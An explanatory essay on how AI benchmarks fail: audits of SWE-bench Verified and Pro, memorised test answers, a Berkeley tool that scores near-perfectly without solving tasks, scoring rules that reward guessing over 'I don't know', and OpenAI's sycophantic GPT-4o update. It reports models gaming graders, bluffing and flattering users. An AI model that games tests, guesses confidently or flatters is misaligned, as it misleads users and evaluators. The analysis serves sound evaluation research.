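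Buyers do look at such figures. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a survey of chief information officers by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. It found that buyers increasingly used public benchmarks as a first filter and then ran their own trials. Its example of a benchmark is Arena rather than SWE-bench, and it also found that security and cost had become more important to buyers. A poor score may therefore keep a model off the shortlist, but the survey gives little reason to think that a good score is enough to win the sale.

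Public authorities have begun to rely on benchmarks too. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 studies.

The headline figures were not strictly comparable because developers did not all run the same number of tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, because some tasks would not run reliably on their systems. If the missing tasks count as failures, a model that passes 75 per cent of 477 tasks has passed about 72 per cent of the full 500.

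### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the test. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these tasks.

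In 35.5 per cent of the 138 tasks, the hidden tests required an incidental detail of the original repair. For example, one task from the code-checking tool pylint is to show a certain kind of information in diagrams. The tests load a function called get_annotation, a name the task description never mentions, so a working patch that uses another name fails immediately. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests covered work that the description left out. One SymPy repair, for instance, fixed three issues, and the task describes only one of them but tests all three.

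These were the tasks o3 had done worst on, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole set. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the 500. If no model could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6 per cent. The best published score was already within three percentage points of that.

Models did have information about the tasks beyond what the descriptions gave. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, depends on a parameter named edit_only, which the task description does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced edit_only around version 4.1.

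OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models about every task: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out what each model had memorized, and another model checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed the answer. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini reproduced much of both when given only a task's ID. OpenAI gives examples rather than a count for each model, so its evidence shows that the models had been exposed to some of the test but not how much.

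OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, advised other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### Five months of SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to be harder than earlier tests and less likely to have been seen by models. For the public tasks they used only projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share it on the same terms. They hoped this would discourage companies from training on the code. They also bought private code from start-ups. The benchmark has 731 public tasks, 858 that Scale AI holds back to check for overfitting later, and 276 on the start-ups' code, for which it publishes only the scores. Reviewers rewrote the task descriptions and, where necessary, listed the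 names that the hidden tests expect. The average repair changes 107 lines in four files.

Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of these tasks too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4 per cent of the total. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and put the figure at 249, or 34.1 per cent. Many of the broken tasks had the same faults as the tasks in Verified. Others had tests that checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. In 9.4 per cent of all the public tasks, this was the fault the engineers named most often.

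OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months after making it. By then, developers had already expressed doubts in footnotes while still publishing their scores. Ganhotra found that OpenAI had put an asterisk beside the Pro score when it launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, citing evidence of memorisation, and that Anthropic had included a similar footnote when it launched Claude Opus 4.7.

### Skill, exposure or a faulty test

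Scores on a coding test can rise because models have become better programmers, have seen more of the test, or are passing faulty tasks without doing the work. All three probably contributed to the rise in SWE-bench scores, and different evidence is relevant to each.

Faults in a fixed test cannot by themselves make scores rise over time, and most of the faults that OpenAI found lower scores. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used AI agents to check 168 benchmarks and found critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks. Leaving out the faulty tasks increased average performance on Verified by 9.9 per cent. But unfair tasks increase the advantage of exposure, because a model that remembers the original repair knows a function name that could not be guessed from the report.

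The figures for Pro show that models were passing many broken tasks. A model that scored 80.3 per cent passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 were broken, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Overly lenient tests were the main fault in about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the broken tasks it passed had some other main fault, and the model had to infer, guess or remember a hidden requirement. With the agents' lower count of broken tasks, the two minimums are 56 and 26.

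The models' recitations prove that exposure happened, but they reveal little about how it affected the score. The 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months. Exposure could therefore account for that whole gain, but it did not necessarily do so, because earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for exposure by comparing models' results on tasks from before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. However, no model in that comparison solved even 5 per cent of the tasks, so there was not much of an effect to detect.

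The best evidence of skill comes from tasks that no model can have seen. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) uses 100 new change requests that practising engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects, keeping their solutions private. Half of the solutions change at least 471 lines. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 63.7 per cent. These scores include partial credit, so they are not shares of tasks solved, and the models may well know the projects' existing code. Even so, memory of old repairs cannot explain results on new tasks, and the best model of 2023 could solve only one in fifty of much smaller ones. Most of the long-run improvement is probably real, but gains of a few points on Verified in its last months deserve little trust.

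Scores also depend on how the tester runs the benchmark. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on a shorter version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7 to 28.3 per cent depending on the scaffold. In the first version of *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 had the top score with 23.3 per cent, which is also OpenAI's starting figure for the eight-month rise. The revised version gives 41.8 per cent for GPT-5 at its high setting, so about a third of the 57-point rise could come from changes in settings and set-up rather than from newer models. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, built its own set-up for the benchmark and checked it by reproducing OpenAI's published result for GPT-5.4, as it describes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

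### High scores without solving a task

To test how far faulty grading could go, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built a tool that searches a benchmark for ways to get credit without doing the work. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, April 2026) reported that the tool got full marks on six of eight benchmarks for AI agents. The team's paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), extends the audit to ten benchmarks and reports near-perfect scores on nine, without solving any tasks. The tool can also repair the flaws it finds. On four of the better-designed benchmarks, repairs cut the share of vulnerable tasks from nearly all to less than a tenth.

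The audit shows what the graders would accept, but no developer is known to have published a score obtained this way. The loopholes matter even if every developer is honest, because models sometimes find such shortcuts on their own.

### Specialising without seeing the test

Even if no question leaks and every grader works, a developer that knows a benchmark consists of Python bug reports can train its model on thousands of other Python bug reports. This is not cheating, and Jimenez and colleagues themselves published 19,000 training tasks of this kind, from 37 projects that do not appear in the test. But the effort may lead the developer to neglect skills that nobody tests.

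In *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Every task people might want done is weighted by its importance to society, and a model's true value is its weighted average performance over all of them. The evaluator knows only some of these tasks, and the developer may know others. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score the test tasks. The developer then builds whichever model it expects to score best, and the test takes place.

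If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of test tasks, the developer gains nothing from improving its model on other tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed list can guarantee the best model for society when the evaluator's knowledge is incomplete. They propose that the evaluator keep its tasks private and choose the test from them at random, so that the developer has to prepare for any task it thinks might come up.

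An example with invented numbers shows why this can work even when the evaluator knows very little. A developer has nine units of effort to divide among three equally important skills, which are fixing bugs, finding security holes and writing documentation. Performance at each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluator has only bug-fixing tasks. If it publishes them, the developer puts all nine units into fixing bugs, so the score is 3 and the average over the three skills is 1. If it keeps them private, and the developer thinks each skill is equally likely to be tested, the developer puts three units into each. The score falls to about 1.7, but the average rises from 1 to about 1.7.

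The outcome depends on what the developer believes about the test. Truong and colleagues show that, when the test is a single random task, society loses at most 4 × B × D compared with the best possible model. B is the largest gap between any two models' scores on the same task. D measures how far the developer's expectations about the test differ from the tasks' real importance, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

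Keeping a test secret helps less the more often the test is used. A single task gives too noisy a score for a leaderboard. Averaging over k tasks divides the variance by about k, but it also shows the developer k tasks in every round. After t rounds, the limit on the loss is proportional to kt / (kt + N), where N is the total number of tasks. If 400 tasks exist and each test uses eight, the fraction is one sixth after ten rounds and one half after fifty. New questions of the same type do not help, because the developer is learning the type. The evaluator has to find out what its test leaves out, for instance from users' complaints, and add it.

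Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds of this game using real models' results on a multiple-choice knowledge test. The loss kept growing when the evaluator never corrected its coverage, and rose and then fell when it did. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and corrected its coverage slowly, which the researchers say many benchmarks do by default. The simulation does not measure how far actual developers narrow their training.

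### Hardt's defence of rankings

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) profiles the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* he accepts nearly all the usual complaints about them, including Goodhart's law. Statisticians recommended locking test data away, but machine-learning researchers put it on the internet and competed over it for years. ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, supported real progress in image recognition for almost a decade, even though this approach should have failed.

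Hardt's explanation is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though scores do not. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories, largely kept their order on ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. They trained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch and got the same ranking. A benchmark can therefore help a researcher choose the better of two methods, even if a score of 80 per cent does not predict how a model will score on other data.

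Hardt thinks this defence is weaker for language models. Researchers in the ImageNet period trained their models on the same data, but each developer now uses its own, so a worse model may rank higher because it was trained more on similar tasks. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the type of task before testing it. In rankings that combine many tasks, adding a weak model to the comparison can also change the order at the top.

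The evidence from coding tests supports his caution. The audit of 168 benchmarks found that removing faulty tasks changed the rankings as well as the scores. Deng and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7 per cent of the public tasks and GPT-5, at its high setting, solved 41.8 per cent. On the start-ups' private code, GPT-5 solved 15.7 per cent and Sonnet 4 only 9.1. Two models are too few to test Hardt's claim, but the difference would matter to a company choosing a model for its own private code.

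Rankings are also not enough for everyone. A company that wants a model to handle its bug reports needs to know how many the model will fix correctly. OpenAI's safety staff also needed to know a model's absolute level of ability, because they used SWE-bench to judge how much it could do unaided.

### Private tests, new tests and published audits

Keeping tests private is the most direct way to deal with exposure, and according to Truong and colleagues it also discourages narrow training. But it makes faults harder to find. OpenAI could audit Verified and the public part of Pro because it had the tasks. Scale AI designed Pro's 858 held-back tasks to mirror the public ones, so a similar share may be broken. Outsiders cannot check, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge this loss of accountability. Private tests also become less private with use, because developers who serve their own models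 see the questions, as they do on Arena.

The problem is worse when the developer controls the test. At the launch of GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a score of 73.1 per cent on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5 for the previous model. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI gave no results for rivals and no information about the benchmark's contents.

Jimenez and colleagues designed their method so that they could keep adding tasks newer than a model's training data, but the industry settled on a fixed list of 500. Some evaluators now replace their tests often. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0 as the company's main coding tests, and the company has already retired earlier editions of both. The SWE-bench team has also released successors, including ProgramBench, in which a model writes a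 whole program from scratch. But scores on a new test can't be compared with older models' scores on the previous one, and each replacement brings new faults that nobody has found yet, as Pro did. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, adds that it is much clearer how developers can raise scores than how anyone can create meaningful tests at the frontier.

Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to publish how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, and what checks they made for leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would give a second score for that part. He wants the same rule for companies' internal tests. OpenAI's record is mixed by this standard. In 2024 it released every reviewer's ratings, but Ganhotra notes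 that when it published its findings on Pro in July 2026, it didn't say which tasks were broken, so other people can't exclude them and recalculate the scores.

Cost is no longer a strong reason not to audit a benchmark. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an AI-assisted audit of 50 complex biology tasks that cost less than $15. On one set of tasks, the method identified 83.3 per cent of the problems that experts had found. But one audit is not enough. Three reviewers had passed every task in SWE-bench Verified, and at least 82 faulty ones were found only after a much stronger model kept failing them.

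Pigott combines several of these remedies. He released 24 of his 100 tasks and held back the rest. Before release, he checked that each engineer's own solution earned full marks and that unchanged code earned none. For nearly half the tasks, he also confirmed that the grader could detect lazy or deliberately deceptive patches. But he selected the final 100 because current models found them difficult. Models may all fail a task because it is hard or because it is unfair, so selecting for difficulty tends to pick up faulty tasks along with hard ones.

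## A scoring rule that rewards guessing

SWE-bench gives a model the same credit for reporting that it cannot fix a bug as for submitting a patch that fails. Most tests of knowledge and reasoning work the same way. This matters because language models often hallucinate, meaning that they make plausible, confident statements that are false. In May 2025 Adam Kalai and fellow researchers asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such guesses persist largely because the industry's tests reward them. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

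### Why a guess always pays

Accuracy, usually the main figure reported, is the share of questions a model gets right. A correct answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model gets the best expected score by answering whenever p is above zero. For example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday still has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point if it guesses a date at random.

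Suppose two models can reliably answer the same 70 out of 100 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the other 30. The second guesses and gets three right, so it outscores the first by 73 to 70 despite giving 27 false answers.

Scores that reward guessing affect conduct only if developers build their models around them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that developers do, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the argument. Developers use scores to choose training data, algorithms and the model they release, so it is hard to get them to adopt a technique that reduces false statements but lowers accuracy. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often it happens.

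Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards to find out how common this kind of grading is. Nine, including SWE-bench, grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader to score replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. The grader is told to give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, so a partly invented answer may score higher than "I don't know". Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and one of the leaderboards belongs to a larger collection with some tests where "I don't know" is the correct answer. But OpenAI and Google cite these benchmarks when they present new models.

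### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains that the grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, but developers often advertise only the percentage marked correct. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows that this figure doesn't distinguish wrong answers from unattempted questions.

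| Result on SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

*Source: OpenAI.*

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy. But when the models gave an answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for o4-mini.

Kalai and colleagues later ran both models again, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers counted. With the instruction, the GPT-5 model almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2, which shows that o4-mini had originally led because it guessed more readily rather than because it knew more. The GPT-5 model's wrong answers also rose, from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent, or nearly ten more wrong answers for each additional right one.

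### A penalty set by a confidence threshold

Examiners have long dealt with guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did and several Indian entrance examinations have done. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty calculated from a confidence threshold t, the probability of being right above which a model ought to answer. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). With probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

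p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Adding pt to both sides gives p > t, so answering is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

With a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) For a model that is 60 per cent sure, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80 per cent, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. With t = 0 there is no penalty, and the score is ordinary accuracy.

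Penalties for wrong answers were already familiar in research on hallucination. Kalai and colleagues further propose stating the penalty in the question itself, and doing so in the main benchmarks, including SWE-bench, rather than in separate hallucination tests. When the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains scores badly if the penalty is small, and one that often guesses scores badly if it is large. Stating the penalty lets a model adjust how readily it answers, so the same model can score best whatever the penalty.

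### Calibration and how to tune to the rule

The rule leads to good decisions only if the model is calibrated, meaning that when it is, for example, 60 per cent sure, it is right about 60 per cent of the time. A model that is 80 per cent sure but right only 60 per cent of the time will answer at t = 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. That loss gives the developer a reason to correct the overconfidence.

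In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions and told them how answers would be scored. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering.

The same experiment tested whether the scoring rule would change a developer's choice. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

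| Model | Accuracy, plain questions | The same, with the check | Score, stated penalty of 1 | The same, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

*Source: Kalai and colleagues.*

For all four models, a developer seeking the highest accuracy would reject the check, while one facing the penalty would adopt it. This is good evidence about which choice each rule favours. But the researchers tested finished models and did not train any under the new rule, so the experiment can't show what developers would do over a whole development cycle.

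Developers could also tune to the new rule. If a model usually answers 40 per cent of a benchmark's questions correctly, its developer can train it to abstain by default on questions of that type, without making it better at recognising what it doesn't know elsewhere. A developer could train a model to be careful when a prompt mentions a penalty and to keep guessing when it doesn't. Ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so good results with stated penalties might not carry over to everyday use. Evaluators would need tests without stated penalties to detect this.

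### AA-Omniscience and the scores of 2026

Two months after the first paper, Artificial Analysis introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines its main score as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no deduction for abstaining. The score runs from −100 to 100 and is the rule above with t = 0.5. At launch only three leading models scored above zero, so answering "I don't know" to all 6,000 questions would have earned a higher score than most models did.

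The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered in part. A low rate means that when the model does not answer correctly, it usually declines or gives a partial answer instead of a wrong one.

Developers do publish figures of this kind. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's technical report for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" calculated in the same way. OpenAI took its SimpleQA comparison from its own report on GPT-5. But Kalai and colleagues also cite Google's launch post for Gemini 3 as an example of a developer featuring SimpleQA accuracy prominently. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, said in 2025 that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction". The *AI Index Report 2026* included AA-Omniscience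 among its measures of factuality.

Results moved a long way in the year after the launch. The table converts the published figures into outcomes per 100 questions.

| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 0 |
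| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 55 | 22 | 23 | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026, revised questions | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |

*Wrong and declined answers, the net scores for November 2025, Opus 4.7's right answers and Fable 5.2's hallucination rate are calculated from the other published figures. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding. Sources: Jackson and colleagues; Artificial Analysis; Live in the Future; OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding.*

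The April scores come from *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*, and that month's hallucination rates come from the commentary site Live in the Future. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's score rose by 30 points and wrong answers fell by a quarter. But the newer model declined to answer only half as often, and its hallucination rate rose. The improvement came from greater knowledge, which is worth having, but the model became slightly more likely to guess when it didn't know the answer. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as the *Nature* paper, so OpenAI had evidently not applied its own researchers' argument to everything it released.

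Hallucination rates differed widely among other developers' models. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a June blog post, lists rates of 94 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28 per cent for GLM-5.2, both Chinese models with downloadable weights. Claude Fable 5's rate was 48 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8's was 36 per cent, the same as its predecessor's. This much variation suggests that accuracy-based leaderboards do not force developers to build models that bluff.

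*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 revision of its benchmark, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. Removing easy questions should affect this rate less than accuracy, because the rate is calculated only from the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. The drop from Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50 per cent therefore probably reflects a real change in how readily Google's models abstain. However, a drop at one developer cannot show that the benchmark caused it, and there is no comparison group like the Welsh ambulance service, which had the same target without the ranking.

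The third-lowest hallucination rate, 8 per cent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model can achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy. The choice of penalty also matters. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67, although it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it failed to get right. If a version of Gemini 4 with a hallucination rate of 4 per cent answered 60 per cent of questions correctly, it would score about 58, below Fable. With a penalty of 3 and the same answers, Gemini would lead by 55 to 43. A buyer who needs reliable medical facts might reasonably prefer the second ranking.

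There is little sign so far that developers have trained on the published questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public questions and on the company's private questions differed by 0.2 points on average. That rules out widespread memorisation of the answers, but not training on similar questions.

OpenAI has also reported progress since GPT-5.5. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Terra reduced factual errors on the company's internal tests from 53.6 to 16.7 per cent. Without the abstention rate, readers cannot tell how much of this reduction came from more correct answers and how much from more abstentions.

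The larger proposal, to change the main benchmarks, has made less visible progress. In one example, Artificial Analysis revised a benchmark of legal work so that a document with a serious invented claim gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This penalizes fabrication but does not reward a model for admitting what it could not establish.

### Errors that begin in training

One objection is that models would hallucinate however they were graded, and Kalai and colleagues' mathematics supports part of this. A pretrained model produces birthdays because people's writing is full of them, but it can't learn them from patterns as it learns spelling, because no pattern connects a person to a date. They prove that, under idealised conditions, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training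 data. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong, even when every statement in the data is true. This is because the number of facts that appear only once gives an estimate of how many are missing from the data altogether, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

This result extends an earlier framework that had no separate concept of truth. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" if it produces any statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one (*Innovation*, 2026). The newer work avoids this problem by defining errors directly and letting models abstain.

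The proof covers only pretraining. Later training can teach a model to abstain, and a simple program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. OpenAI accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but argues that grading discourages developers from removing errors that training has introduced.

Even in that form, the claim is easy to overstate. The GPT-5 model in the SimpleQA comparison made about a third as many errors as o4-mini and scored two points lower on accuracy. OpenAI released it while most leaderboards still ranked by accuracy, so developers can accept a slightly lower score when they want to. Blaming the benchmarks also suits OpenAI, which chooses the figures in its own announcements.

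### Whether users want to hear "I don't know"

GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer half of the questions on SimpleQA, and a chatbot that did the same with its users' questions might lose those users to a more confident rival. If so, a better scoring rule would conflict with users' preference for pleasing answers, which companies also measure and reward.

The Arena rankings of late April 2026 give some reason to doubt that users punish caution heavily. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* reported that Claude Opus models held the top places in most categories, while GPT-5.5 was seventh for text. Claude Opus 4.7 had declined to answer far more often than GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience. However, Arena's visitors mostly ask for things other than obscure facts, and voters may have preferred the Claude models for unrelated reasons.

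Besides answering in full or refusing, a model can leave out a doubtful detail, ask what the user meant, or reply "sometime in autumn" when it is unsure of the exact date. Such replies may be more useful than a refusal, but the proposed rule sorts replies only into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Kalai and colleagues deliberately kept the rule simple and would like future benchmarks to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

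## User approval as a product metric: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI used these ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model. The update reached all users on 25 April, and they complained right away that it praised almost anything. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them and validate what they already think. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

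### A new ingredient in the reward

OpenAI admitted in a short post of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that several reward signals rate the model's responses during reinforcement learning. One may reflect whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

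An example with invented numbers shows why the weight given to user approval matters. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a tenth of the reward, the candid answer earns the higher reward, 0.77 to 0.63. If it makes up four tenths, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68, even though both answers' scores on the main signal are unchanged.

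OpenAI's explanation is similar. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment, and neither post compares versions trained with and without the thumbs data. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more definitely that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

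### How the update passed its tests

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions, checked its safety, and had experienced staff talk to it at length, a practice the company informally calls a "vibe check". It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users while others kept the old one. If a company assigns users at random, the groups should differ only by chance, so a clear difference in their behaviour must come from the product. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

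Such a test can measure what people like very reliably, but only while it is running. Suppose 1,000 people try a more flattering version. It makes each of them slightly happier during the conversation, a benefit worth 1 point, but encourages 50 of them to go ahead with a bad plan that later harms each of them by 40 points. The test records the gain of 1,000 points but misses the loss of 2,000, which happens outside the app after the test has ended. Users who have just asked for advice usually can't tell whether it was good, so their ratings don't reveal the problem either.

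The A/B test of the April update was favourable, as were most of the results on fixed questions, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's published guidelines told models to avoid sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it, so the company had to weigh good figures against a few people's unease. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

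OpenAI took several days to withdraw the update. It monitored early use over the weekend and late on Sunday changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. All this could have happened without anyone gaming a measure, because the users who tried the update did like it.

### Return visits and usage goals

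Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others on condition of anonymity. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, and that some colleagues had questioned why usage mattered. A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, confirmed that OpenAI looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". She said the company aims to help users "thrive and reach their goals".

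Four unnamed employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the April version, known internally as HH. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, however, wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". If the employees are right, OpenAI received a more specific warning than it has admitted.

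The March version that OpenAI restored was also flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted publicly that more than one recent update had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". The March version was one of these updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less, and some users complained that it was colder. Four employees with access to the company's Slack said that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October, citing competitive pressure. They said he linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Their account is evidence of pressure to increase usage, but it does not show that the goal changed how the model behaved.

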